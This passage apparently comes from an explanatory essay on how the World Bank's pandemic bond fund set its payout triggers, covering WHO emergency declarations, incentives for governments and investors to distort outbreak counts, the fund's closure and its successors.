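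An alternative was to pay when the WHO declared an international emergency, a decision that rests on expert judgment. For COVID-19, this would have released the money 77 days before AIR's second report. For Ebola in the Congo, it would have done much less to speed up payment, because the WHO did not declare an emergency until July 17, 2019, almost a year after the epidemic began. Madhav and colleagues cite research showing that the committees advising on these declarations have applied their criteria inconsistently. Tying money to a declaration could also influence the decision, especially since the WHO was one of the organisations that spent the PEF's money.

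Precise triggers have a similar weakness if interested parties produce the numbers. The WHO relied largely on governments' reports. A government that confirms an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism, so it has a reason to report slowly. If Uganda had confirmed 19 Ebola deaths, confirming one more could have brought the Congo $90 million but would mostly have harmed Uganda. Investors also stood to gain from slow counting. Their bonds matured on July 15, 2020, only 90 days after AIR's second report, and if the counts had lagged long enough, they would have got all their money back.

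Officials can also have the opposite incentive. In Sierra Leone, health officials told Erikson that they needed "bad numbers" to attract foreign aid. Honest counts can also take a long time to collect. A freelance worker who collects health data there described walking 21 miles to a village and 21 miles back. The countries that most needed the insurance were therefore often the least able to prove that they qualified.

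Earthquake insurance largely avoids this problem because instruments measure the trigger. Ritchie and Plant note that a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours of the 2010 Haiti earthquake that it would pay. Testing sewage for viruses might eventually provide a similar measure for some diseases, but Madhav and colleagues caution that a trigger based on rising concentrations would need better methods and a longer record of normal levels.

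The World Bank shelved plans for a second sale of bonds in 2020 and closed the PEF in April 2021. Daniel Clarke of the Centre for Disaster Protection argued in Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* that the bank should have improved the experiment instead. The PEF's successors rely more on judgment. The Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025) provide for "rapid and flexible" grants, and in 2026 the fund offered them for an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa after the WHO declared an emergency on May 17. According to allAfrica, the money depended on requests from countries and regional bodies. Such a fund can respond to a disaster that nobody foresaw, but a health minister cannot know beforehand whether any money will come or how much.

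A fund can also combine the two approaches, as the draft accident clause for AI developers does with fixed thresholds and an investigator's judgment. The PEF did this through its cash window, but kept only a small part of its money there. Madhav and colleagues recommend written rules for who may release such money and on what grounds, and describe triggers that pay in stages as a disaster grows. The PEF's Ebola cover paid in stages, but the first payment required 250 deaths. A first payment of $5 million at the tenth confirmed death in any one country would have reached the Congo far sooner, and a false alarm would have cost little.
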